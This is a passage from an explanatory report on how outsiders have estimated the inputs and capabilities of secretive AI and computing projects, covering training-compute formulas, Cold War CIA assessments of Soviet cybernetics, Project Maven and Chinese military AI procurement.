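# How well outsiders have inferred the true capabilities of secretive AI projects

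## What outsiders try to find out and how their estimates can be scored

Armies classify their AI programmes, and firms keep their best methods from competitors. A closed project is an AI effort whose owners withhold its methods, resources or results from the public. Since the 1950s, outsiders, meaning people without authorised access, have tried to work out what such projects contain. They include intelligence analysts, rival firms, journalists and academics. Sometimes the facts come out later, in a scientific paper, a company filing, a court record, a declassified file or the release of the system itself. In ten cases, from American estimates of Soviet cybernetics to the unreleased models of 2026, what outsiders said at the time can be compared with what such disclosures later showed.

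The comparison is difficult because a closed project hides several things at once. Outsiders may not know that it exists. If they do, they may still not know its inputs (chips, money, staff, data), its method, or what the finished system can do. An analyst can count a laboratory's chips correctly and still badly misjudge its model. Another can see that a system plays a game better than any human but misunderstand how it does so. Each claim about a project should therefore be judged separately, and it is especially important to distinguish estimates of inputs from estimates of capability.

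Inferring capability from inputs has also become less reliable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, still describes the amount of computation used in training as the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before deployment, but reports that the correlation has weakened. Developers now get some of their gains in other ways, such as letting a model work longer on each question or training it on text written by other models.

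### The kinds of evidence

Publications are the easiest evidence to get. Papers and patents show what a group was working on some time ago and who belonged to it, and a sudden stop in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, as Rudolf Peierls recounted in a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books. Flerov was right, but he could not judge the project's size or progress from the missing papers.

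Hiring provides similar evidence. Job advertisements show which skills a project lacks, and its headcount roughly limits how much it can attempt. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce an international AI agreement, lists monitoring researchers' employment as one way to find hidden facilities, alongside sales records, building permits and satellite images.

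Purchases of chips and power are easier to detect. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity and turn it into heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) draws about 10 megawatts. Satellites can identify such a site by its cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Wasil and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a good measurement of the energy reaching a data center should allow a reasonable approximation of the computation done there.

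This evidence rarely shows whose computation it was or what it was for. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and the data centers behind them, as acknowledging that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it and how much, because AI companies rent capacity under arrangements that are sometimes secret.

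To judge capability, outsiders rely on demonstrations and on systems they can query. A demonstration, such as a public match or a set of published test scores, shows that the system achieved a particular result at least once, but the owner chooses the task and conditions and usually presents the best attempt. A system that anyone can query is better evidence because outsiders can choose the questions, repeat them, and observe the system's speed, price and characteristic mistakes. They can still test only the version on offer, and the owner may have a stronger one it hasn't released.

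A leak is information that someone with access gives to outsiders. It can be the most precise evidence available, but it needs to be counted separately from outsiders' estimates, because a newspaper that prints a leaked figure has not inferred anything. The figure is only as reliable as the person who supplied it, and it may have been planted to mislead. Lavrenti Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, feared that the atomic secrets his spies brought from Britain were planted, though they were genuine.

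When other methods fail, outsiders extrapolate from public trends in chip speeds, budgets or test scores, and assume that the secretive project is on the trend or some distance ahead of it. This requires no access to the project, but it fails when the project has discovered something new, which is often why its owner keeps it secret.

### Putting numbers on the inputs

Most modern input estimates concern a few quantities. A neural network contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which it learns during training. Its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The work of training consists of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, each of them one FLOP, and the total over the whole run is the training compute. Two formulas give this total. The first counts the operations:

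training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's methods page, explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the network to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, or four, for a total of six.

The formula includes only active parameters because a model with a "mixture of experts" design uses only some of its parameters for each token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, only the 100 billion count. An outsider who learns the total and assumes the model is "dense", meaning that it uses every parameter for every token, will overestimate its training compute tenfold.

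The second formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. According to Epoch AI, it is usually 30–50% for large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other.

A hypothetical project that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, uses about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If an outsider knows everything except the utilisation, the usual range for it gives an estimate of 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is tolerable. If the chip count is a guess between 5,000 and 20,000, the estimate varies fourfold even when the utilisation is known exactly.

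Even a good estimate of training compute doesn't determine how large a model is or how much data it was trained on. By the first formula, 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 520 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one with 260 billion on 20 trillion. An outsider needs a separate fact to choose between them.

Developers use the same arithmetic to estimate the training compute of their own models. The European Commission (2025) included both formulas in its guidelines for companies that must work out whether a model crosses a compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. In one worked example, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Although developers have full access to their own logs, the Commission allows them an error margin of 30%, partly because they may have to make the estimate before training ends.

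Outsiders often lack the numbers for either formula, so they may estimate training compute from test scores instead. Epoch AI fits a curve of score against training compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate a closed model's compute from its score. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the known values one at a time and estimated each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That accuracy is respectable, but the models in the check resembled those used to fit the curve. Developers learn to get better performance from the same amount of compute, so the method will tend to overestimate the compute of later models. Epoch AI did not apply it to "reasoning" models, which use extra computation on each answer.

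### Scoring an estimate

The natural score for an estimated quantity is the factor of error, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. An outsider who estimates 20,000 chips when there were 10,000 is off by a factor of 2, and so is one who estimates 5,000. Plain differences would not be comparable, because the quantities range from thousands to 26-digit numbers. The direction of each error has to be recorded separately, because an average of the factors would not show a tendency to guess high. In Epoch AI's check, the estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was too high by a factor of 4.6, while the one for Meta's Llama 3 405B was too low by a factor of about 1.5.

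Claims about method and capability are harder to classify, and a finer scale than right, partly right and wrong would be false precision. A claim is right if disclosure confirms the part that distinguished it from other explanations proposed at the time. It is partly right if the general idea holds but an important element is wrong. For example, an analyst might say that a new drone chooses its own targets, and it later emerges that a pilot chose them and the drone steered itself for the last stretch. The analyst was right that the drone had some autonomy but wrong about who chose the targets, which was the most important decision. A claim too vague for any disclosure to contradict, such as "the laboratory is working on better reasoning", earns no credit for being true.

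Careful outsiders also state how unsure they are, and those statements can be scored too. Epoch AI gives its figures for compute, parameters and training data one of three labels, each standing for a 90% interval. The descriptions of typical evidence come from the copy of the database that underlies Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

| Label | Margin either way | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
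| Confident | about 3 times | specific technical details from a primary or reliable source |
| Likely | about 10 times | a detailed leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast, the size of a data center |
| Speculative | about 31 times | the compute of other models with similar abilities |

If the labels are sound, the true value should fall inside the band about nine times in ten. At the lowest confidence level, "speculative", an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a band from roughly 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶, a factor of almost a thousand. Epoch AI gives the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as an example of a speculative figure because the estimate rests on second-hand reporting. If such an estimate turns out to be close to the truth, the estimators deserve only modest credit, because they said it could easily be wrong. Confidently stating a narrow range that turns out not to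 contain the true value is a worse result.

### Where the scores can mislead

Estimates can be scored only for projects that someone eventually disclosed. Projects that stayed hidden, including any that outsiders missed completely, are left out, which makes outsiders' record look better than it is. The United States nearly missed the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, which it detected with a long-range monitoring system that was ready only just in time. The historian David Holloway points out in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that without this system the test might have remained secret.

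In AI the unseen part could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to their owners but had located the facilities for only 15%. Epoch AI had searched only for large sites, so the 15% doesn't show how much a full effort would find. Koopmanschap and Barten still estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. AI models can also go uncounted. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and named 22 others that it could not rule out as being that large. Neither list could include unannounced models. Any success rate drawn from known cases therefore applies best to big projects that ended in a product, and much less to small, classified or abandoned ones.

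Agreement among outsiders is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ten articles with the same figure may all go back to one leaked document or one analyst's newsletter, and should then be scored as a single estimate. Estimates calculated in different ways are not independent either if their inputs share a source, since a parameter count and a chip count from the same anonymous source will both be unreliable if the source is. Agreement is stronger evidence when the estimates rely on sources that would be wrong for different reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images for this reason, as an independent check on building permits and company publications.

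The last difficulty is that people who disclose information usually have an interest in how they look. A company may want customers to think its costs are low and investors to think its computing power is vast. An army may exaggerate a weapon's capabilities to deter an enemy, or understate them to a legislature. Many developers disclose little. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute.

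A disclosure can be accurate and still mislead, depending on what the developer counts. Under the European Commission's rules, a company that generates 100 private samples of synthetic text and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. It may leave out exploratory research and failed experiments whose results it threw away, as well as the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to teach the new one. A correct figure for the final run can therefore be a small part of the computation the project used. An outsider who had estimated the whole would appear to be wrong by a large factor, when in fact the two numbers measured different things. An estimate can be scored against a disclosure only after establishing that both refer to the same quantity, and most of the argument over some of the field's best-known figures is about whether they do.

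## American estimates of Soviet cybernetics and computing, 1958–1991

The Soviet Union was unusually open about its plans to run the economy with computers. Its scientists described the plans in books, journals and speeches, which American analysts collected and translated. But the analysts had very little evidence of results, and they could not tell how many computers existed, whether the leadership would pay for more, or what the ministries thought of the plans.

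### What cybernetics meant in Moscow

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics in 1948 as a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system acts, observes the result and corrects itself. In Stalin's last years the Soviet press attacked the subject as "a modish pseudo-science", but under Khrushchev it became respectable and then fashionable. Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet science, recounts the change in Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009). Researchers in fields that had suffered under Stalin adopted the new name for protection. Geneticists now worked on "biological cybernetics" and mathematical economists on "economic cybernetics". In popular use, "cybernetics" came to mean computers in general.

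Soviet economists had the most ambitious plan. They saw the planned economy as one feedback system and proposed regional computer centers that would gather economic data and exchange it over a national network. The volume *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* set out the possibilities in October 1961, in time for the Communist Party's Twenty-Second Congress. The Congress then adopted a program that listed cybernetics among the sciences needed to build communism.

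Some Americans saw this as a strategy for winning the Cold War. If computers could make central planning efficient, the Soviet Union might outproduce the West and flood its markets. One American reviewer of the 1961 volume suggested that Khrushchev may have been thinking partly of cybernetics when he made his threat to "bury" the West.

### The alarm of 1962

The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics, and John J. Ford led its task force. On 15 October 1962, at Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's house, Ford warned Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials about Soviet cybernetics. News that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk. Two days later Ford sent a written summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to President Kennedy. He sent it as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on the matter. He wrote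 that the Communist countries had a joint programme to decide the East–West conflict through cybernetics and that the United States had nothing comparable.

Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy on 20 October, during the missile crisis. He wrote of an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" and predicted that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have a radically new production technology, in which self-teaching computers ran whole complexes of industries by "closed-loop" control, adjusting the machinery without waiting for an operator. If American neglect continued, he concluded, "we are finished". The memo came three days after Ford's summary and made much the same case, so the two are best scored as a single estimate.

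In November the President asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' efforts, and Wiesner convened a panel of mathematicians, engineers, psychologists and economists. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, had already written in a letter of 1 November that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research American corporations were doing, and that nobody had worked out how to make good use of all the economic data the Soviets collected. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also took part, later recalled telling Wiesner that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". Meanwhile, the Hungarian émigré George Paloczi-Horvath was warning of a coming "computer-gap", like the supposed missile gap. Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme". He could find only one modern automated plant, a champagne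 bottling plant, when he toured the Soviet Union in 1964.

By then the panel, which had met several times in 1963, had lapsed after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation. The CIA kept reporting, and in February 1964 it sent a secret study of Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred officials.

### The network that was never built

The CIA's later reports contained more specific claims. In 1964 its analysts suggested that architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the center of a national information system, on a site already chosen in Moscow. In 1965 they expected "satellite" computer centers to be linked, region by region, by 1967. In 1966 they identified 350 computer centers that might become nodes of the network.

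Gerovitch compares these claims with Soviet memoirs and later research. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which the government founded in 1963 to develop the system, began with a few rooms and no computer. It received its first machine, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. Its first network consisted of that machine and a better one in Leningrad. The institute's building took more than ten years to finish. Computer centers elsewhere rarely had more than one computer and were not connected to each other, and in 1968 all of Lithuania had nine machines. The 350 centers may well have existed, but they were not becoming a network, so the forecast for 1967 was wrong.

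Viktor Glushkov, the director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, made the most determined attempt to build a nationwide computer network to manage the Soviet economy. His plan, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, also proposed replacing cash with electronic payments. According to the New East Digital Archive, he had been promised the support of the Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Alexei Kosygin. Both were absent when the Politburo considered OGAS on 1 October 1970. According to Danny Reviews' review of *How Not to Network a Nation*, Benjamin Peters's history of the project, the meeting left the plan "neither fully rejected nor approved". Without a clear decision from the top, Glushkov could not make rival ministries cooperate.

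Historians mostly blame politics for the Soviet failure to build a civilian computer network. Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames infighting among institutions rather than technical backwardness, since the Soviet armed forces had working networks. Gerovitch describes officials who saw computerised planning as a threat to their power and delayed it with endless reviews and reorganisations. In the mid-1960s the cybernetic economists asked the Ministry of Defense to open its network to civilian use. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for while the economists got none, and that neither would get any if they cooperated.

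Outsiders could learn that the civilian network was in trouble before the archives opened. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, published a regular review of the Soviet computing press. *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 1, No. 3* (Holland, 1971) included an article on the lack of progress with the State Network of Computer Centers.

### A CIA assessment of Soviet artificial intelligence

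*Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, a July 1964 CIA report based chiefly on open Soviet literature, made three judgments specific enough to check for accuracy (CIA, 1964). It estimated that Soviet research was about as advanced as American research, that significant theoretical achievements were "highly probable" within five years, and that Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment once theories had become designs.

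The best evidence for the first two came from work on pattern recognition at the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow. Emmanuil Braverman had proposed measuring several features of each image and treating the measurements as the coordinates of a point. If images of the same letter or digit produce points that lie close together, a machine can learn to recognise them by finding the boundaries between the clusters. Mark Aizerman devised two ways to find these boundaries. In one, the machine drew random planes between the clusters and then erased the parts that separated nothing. In the other, it surrounded each training example with a "potential" that weakened with distance, and assigned a new image to the class with the highest potential at that image's point. With ten training examples of each digit, the second method made no mistakes when distinguishing five handwritten digits,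 and recognised 85% of test images when distinguishing all ten digits.

The forecast about theory was right. In 1968 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, at the same institute, published the first results of a theory of how many examples a machine needs to learn reliably. The theory became a foundation of machine learning, and in the 1990s researchers combined it with Aizerman's potentials to make a widely used family of classifiers.

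The claim of parity held for pattern recognition, but much American research concerned "heuristic programming", in which a computer searches for a solution using rules of thumb. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) described the Soviets as latecomers to that field whose methods resembled and built on American work. The 1964 analysts had noted that such comparisons were difficult because an American who favoured a particular approach would mark the Soviets down for neglecting it, while an opponent of that approach would credit them with avoiding a dead end.

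The prediction about equipment was the weakest of the three. Soviet engineers could design good computers, such as the BESM-6 of 1965, which performed up to a million operations per second. The 1966 report attributed Soviet weakness in computing to production technology rather than a lack of scientific knowledge, and later evidence supports that explanation.

### Measuring the lag in hardware

Computers were easier to assess than plans for an automated society, and RAND began by cataloguing them. *Soviet Cybernetics Technology* (Ware and Holland, 1963) annotated translated articles on eight machines and noted where one account contradicted others. Willis Ware also sat on Wiesner's panel. RAND's later review covered complaints in the Soviet press as well as announcements. *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 1, No. 2* (Holland, 1971) reported that one ministry had found only 27% of the engineers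 and 40% of the applied mathematicians it wanted. *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 3, No. 1* (Holland, 1973) described a much-praised management system at a television factory in Lvov that needed more accounting staff than the arrangements it replaced.

Measurement became easier still when the Soviet Union started copying American computers. The Ryad series, developed with East European allies, imitated IBM's System/360, a family of machines that could run the same software. RAND had heard of the plan through a leak. According to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, a very senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences disclosed it about ten years earlier, although the official history dated the decision to December 1969. The leak was right about the design but gave little indication of timing. When the series went on show in May 1973, very little of the equipment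 was working.

The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) calculated that the Soviet Union and its allies had produced only 10–15% of the computers expected for 1971–75. In another assessment, the CIA put the Soviet bloc about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s and expected the gap to widen.

The fullest account is the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). For most hardware, it measured the Soviet lag by counting the years from when an American product first reached customers to when a functionally equivalent Soviet one did.

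| Technology | US lead in years | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 | chips of equal capacity |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 | Soviet chips and their US models |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 | SM series and its US models |
| Mainframes | 7–8 | Ryad and IBM's 360 and 370 |
| High-performance disks | about 10 | drives of similar capacity |
| Large software systems | 5–10 | analysts' overall estimate |

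American analysts drew their evidence from catalogues, export brochures, Soviet articles, émigrés and trade fairs. At Leipzig in 1983 the Soviets exhibited a minicomputer that was not running, and at Budapest that year they showed a scale model of a new Ryad machine. An American firm had evaluated one Soviet microprocessor it received in 1978. The analysts thought the advertised specifications of the Ryad-2 computers were too optimistic, but they had no direct access to one to check. According to Soviet descriptions, the Elbrus-1 could have up to ten processors, but one source knew only of machines with a single processor and one machine with two.

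Dates of first delivery understate how far behind a country is if it makes few machines or makes them badly. Companies outside the Communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. For mainframes, the analysts thought allowing for quantity, quality and value for money would add about four years to the gap.

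Later disclosures haven't supplied a single true figure for the lag, because it depends on whether one counts prototypes, deliveries or machines in everyday use. Later evidence confirms that the Soviets were behind, and the shortages that Gerovitch documents suggest that ordinary users were worse off than the dates imply. The 1985 forecasts were also reasonable. The analysts expected no Soviet supercomputer before 1985 and thought that the first would be the Elbrus-2, which Soviet engineers completed in the mid-1980s. The analysts also gave about even odds of a major breakthrough in a field such as optical computing. No such breakthrough had rescued Soviet computing by 1991, but one failure doesn't show that even odds were wrong.

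The CIA's estimates of military computing were less certain, because it had studied civilian machines and assumed they were representative of military ones. It had no firm evidence that any particular Soviet weapon contained a microprocessor, but it expected to find some.

### Were plans mistaken for achievements?

Gerovitch argues that CIA analysts apparently confused the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians with government policy. That describes Ford's warning well but is less fair to the 1966 report, which called the national network a "planned application" and judged the work to be at an early stage. The report also said that Americans who had attended a Soviet conference on automatic control had the impression that most computer control was still being planned or had only limited uses.

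Even so, those authors reported a "marked acceleration" of the Soviet effort, partly because six new institutes had roughly doubled the number devoted to cybernetics. They also reported that the institutes in Yerevan and Baku were reorganised computer centers, so some of the growth was a change of name. They knew that the network did not yet exist, but they treated new institutes, journals and conferences as signs that it would be built.

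The analysts had good reason to watch Soviet cybernetics closely. An intelligence service has to warn of threats before it is certain of them, Sputnik had surprised Americans in 1957, and the Communist Party had endorsed cybernetics. Schlesinger was also cautious, writing only that the new technology "may" exist by 1970. But none of this justifies Ford's confidence in describing a central Soviet strategy that America was ignoring at its peril. Arrow doubted the threat within weeks of Ford's talk, without access to Soviet archives, because he asked what planners could actually do with their data.

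Simon pointed out that the panel also had a reason to agree with the CIA, since a dangerous Soviet programme would have brought American artificial intelligence research all the money it could use. The panelists' scepticism deserves extra weight because it went against their interests.

By 1985 the CIA was attributing the Soviet lag in computing to disputes between ministries, poor coordination between designers and factories, and officials' fear that computers would weaken their control of information. Forecasters who took such obstacles seriously in 1962 would have judged a national network much less likely.

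## Military AI programmes since 2017

The Pentagon announced its best-known AI project, Chinese army units published notices of what they bought, and a Turkish company advertised a drone that could select its own targets. Outsiders who studied these programmes had more direct evidence than the analysts of Soviet cybernetics, who relied mainly on translated journals. They learned a good deal about what each military wanted from AI, but much less about how well the systems worked or whether a person or a machine had chosen the target of a particular attack.

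### Project Maven before and after Google

Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, founded Project Maven in April 2017 with the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). The team's "first task" was to help analysts search drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. It would use computer vision, in which a neural network finds and labels objects in images. Work then wanted to extend the technology to other areas of intelligence.

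Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven, described it at a public conference that summer. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, the software would look for 38 classes of object, and Cukor hoped it would let one analyst do the work of two or three. He said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

The first results came from a trial on video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. Officials told the press that the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and several updates. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) also reported plans to use the algorithms on video from the larger Predator and Reaper drones, and eventually to install them on the drones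 themselves.

Google's involvement remained secret until March 2018, when Conger and Cameron (2018) revealed it in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, using a leak from anonymous sources. Google responded that its technology was "for non-offensive uses only" (Fortune, 2018). But some 3,100 employees signed a letter objecting to building technology for military surveillance with "potentially lethal outcomes", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Google employees demand end to company's AI work with Defense Department*.

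A second leak concerned the revenue Google expected from the work. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million. The Intercept (2018) obtained emails in which Google's business development team expected revenue to start at $15 million and eventually reach $250 million a year. These were sales forecasts rather than the value of the contract, and Google declined to renew the contract before they could be tested. Still, an outsider who judged Google's ambitions by the $9 million figure would have greatly underestimated them.

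Critics used the published documents to predict what Maven would do. In April 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, concluded that the systems would flag people and objects for human review, and that this would sometimes lead to missile strikes on them. Academics went further in a May 2018 letter published by ICRAC, which campaigns for limits on military robots. They pointed to the plan to install image analysis on drones, including armed ones, and wrote that the world would then be "just a short step away" from letting drones kill automatically. Supporters saw a more ordinary modernisation. CNAS's *Project Maven brings AI to the fight against ISIS* (2017) presented Maven as the moment when the military began to catch up with commercial AI.

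### How the military used Maven

After the controversy, it became harder to learn about Maven. Its budget is classified, and the Pentagon has exempted it from freedom of information requests for years. Much of the later evidence comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026. Interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she said that officials had publicly denied any link with targeting, but that she could trace "quite robustly" that targeting was the intention.

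One case in her book closely matches EFF's prediction. In October 2019 American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm workers on their way home. NPR reported on the attack that year and later investigated it, but Maven's role became public only in 2026.

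The academics' warning has held up less well. The Pentagon did try to put Maven's algorithms on drones, but Manson explained in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit to different aircraft, and that some manufacturers preferred their own. The US has been developing other autonomous weapons, with mixed results. In Maven itself, a commander still makes the final decision to strike, but human involvement has shrunk. When Manson studied the system in 2023 and 2024, software was replacing people at three of the six points in the decision process where they had been involved.

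Outsiders also had a poor idea of how widely the military used Maven. In May 2018 an officer told Breaking Defense (2018) that it was in "five or six locations" in the Middle East and Africa. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, says it reached more than 60 sites during 2018. Some of the difference may be due to growth later in the year or a narrower meaning of "site".

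By 2022 Maven had become a platform that combined many sources of intelligence, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to help Ukraine. On its busiest day the corps passed 267 possible targets to the Ukrainians. In September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that capacity rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day after the military added large language models. These figures show that the armed forces rely on Maven, but they don't measure how many of the targets were correct.

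### How accurate Maven was

The little that has come out about Maven's accuracy is less flattering than the first announcements. In December 2017 the team also took its algorithms to Somalia, where they worked badly. The software processed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it marked so many things that the analysts soon stopped using it. The team then sent a specialist to work beside the analysts and adjust the software. During a live raid, it eventually detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong.

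That does not necessarily contradict the 80% officials had announced. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles and the software marks 200 objects, of which 80 are vehicles. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its detections are false. Officials did not say which rate they meant, and conditions in Somalia differed from those in the Middle East.

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. This is better evidence than the 2017 figures because it includes a human baseline and was unfavourable to the project. But outsiders can't tell how large the gap would be in combat without the test images, the time allowed and the number of false alarms. Maven may also have improved since 2017 despite the repeated figure of 60%, because the tasks were different. The first trial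 involved people, cars and buildings seen from a small drone, whereas in Ukraine the algorithms had to find tanks, sometimes in snow and on satellite images.

Supporters have also claimed that Maven would save civilians. One member of the team argued that it could have prevented the American drone strike that killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. Shabibi examined early use in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that AI had reduced it. Outsiders cannot settle either argument while the number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified, because they cannot compare strikes with and without it. They also depend on what the military tells them about individual strikes. When Airwars asked about a strike in February 2024 that killed a civilian, a US spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used".

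The Pentagon announced Project Maven and insiders leaked Google's role, so outsiders earn no credit for discovering it. EFF was right about its purpose. The academics were partly right, because the plan they feared was real, but the step proved much longer than they thought. Neither critics nor supporters made an early estimate of Maven's performance that was precise enough to score, though anyone who expected the 80% figure to hold elsewhere was too optimistic.

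### Chinese military AI in purchasing records

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) says more about its ambitions than about its equipment. In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping urged it to speed up "intelligentization", which broadly means using AI and related technologies for defense. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined what the PLA was actually buying. According to CSET, the study sampled more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020. Of these, 343 were contracts for AI-related equipment.

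The contracts covered autonomous vehicles, surveillance, maintenance and logistics, electronic warfare, training simulations, command systems and target recognition. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

A purchase is better evidence than a speech because a unit has committed money to a particular product. It still doesn't show that the supplier delivered the product, that it worked or that soldiers used it. The published records also leave out secret purchases and systems that the military builds for itself, so 343 contracts is a minimum for one year and a poor guide to the total. Labels can inflate the count, since a seller may call ordinary software "intelligent" because the buyer wants AI, much as some Soviet computer centers became institutes of cybernetics. Counting contracts also gives a maintenance program the same weight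 as a fleet of autonomous boats.

Intentions are even harder to infer from such records. In Breaking Defense's *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept* (2021), CSET researchers linked China's purchases to an American plan for the services to fight as one force. That link is plausible, but most modern armies would want surveillance software and autonomous vehicles regardless of American plans.

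Later work shows that analysts can see either a new private industry or the old state one, depending on whether they count suppliers or rank them by contracts. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that most suppliers were private technology companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most AI awards were state-owned companies or defense-affiliated research institutions. Both findings can be true if many private firms win a contract or two each while a few state groups win many.

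CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* took its evidence from Chinese military journals, in which defense specialists described technical problems that could hold the PLA back. Their accounts are useful evidence against the assumption that everything the PLA buys works, although specialists who want larger budgets have a reason to emphasize shortcomings. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe heavy investment in AI, but they are also outside estimates, so they can't confirm another outside estimate.

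The purchasing records establish that the PLA was buying AI equipment in 2020, as the study said. The study was also right about the broad uses for which units were seeking equipment, but no disclosure has confirmed how the PLA would use it in a war. No disclosure makes it possible to judge whether the study was right about the equipment's performance or whether the estimate of $1.6 billion was accurate.

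### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a "loitering munition", a small drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target and explodes. It became famous because of a short passage in a UN report, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The passage was about fighting in 2020 between forces allied with the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli and those of General Khalifa Haftar.

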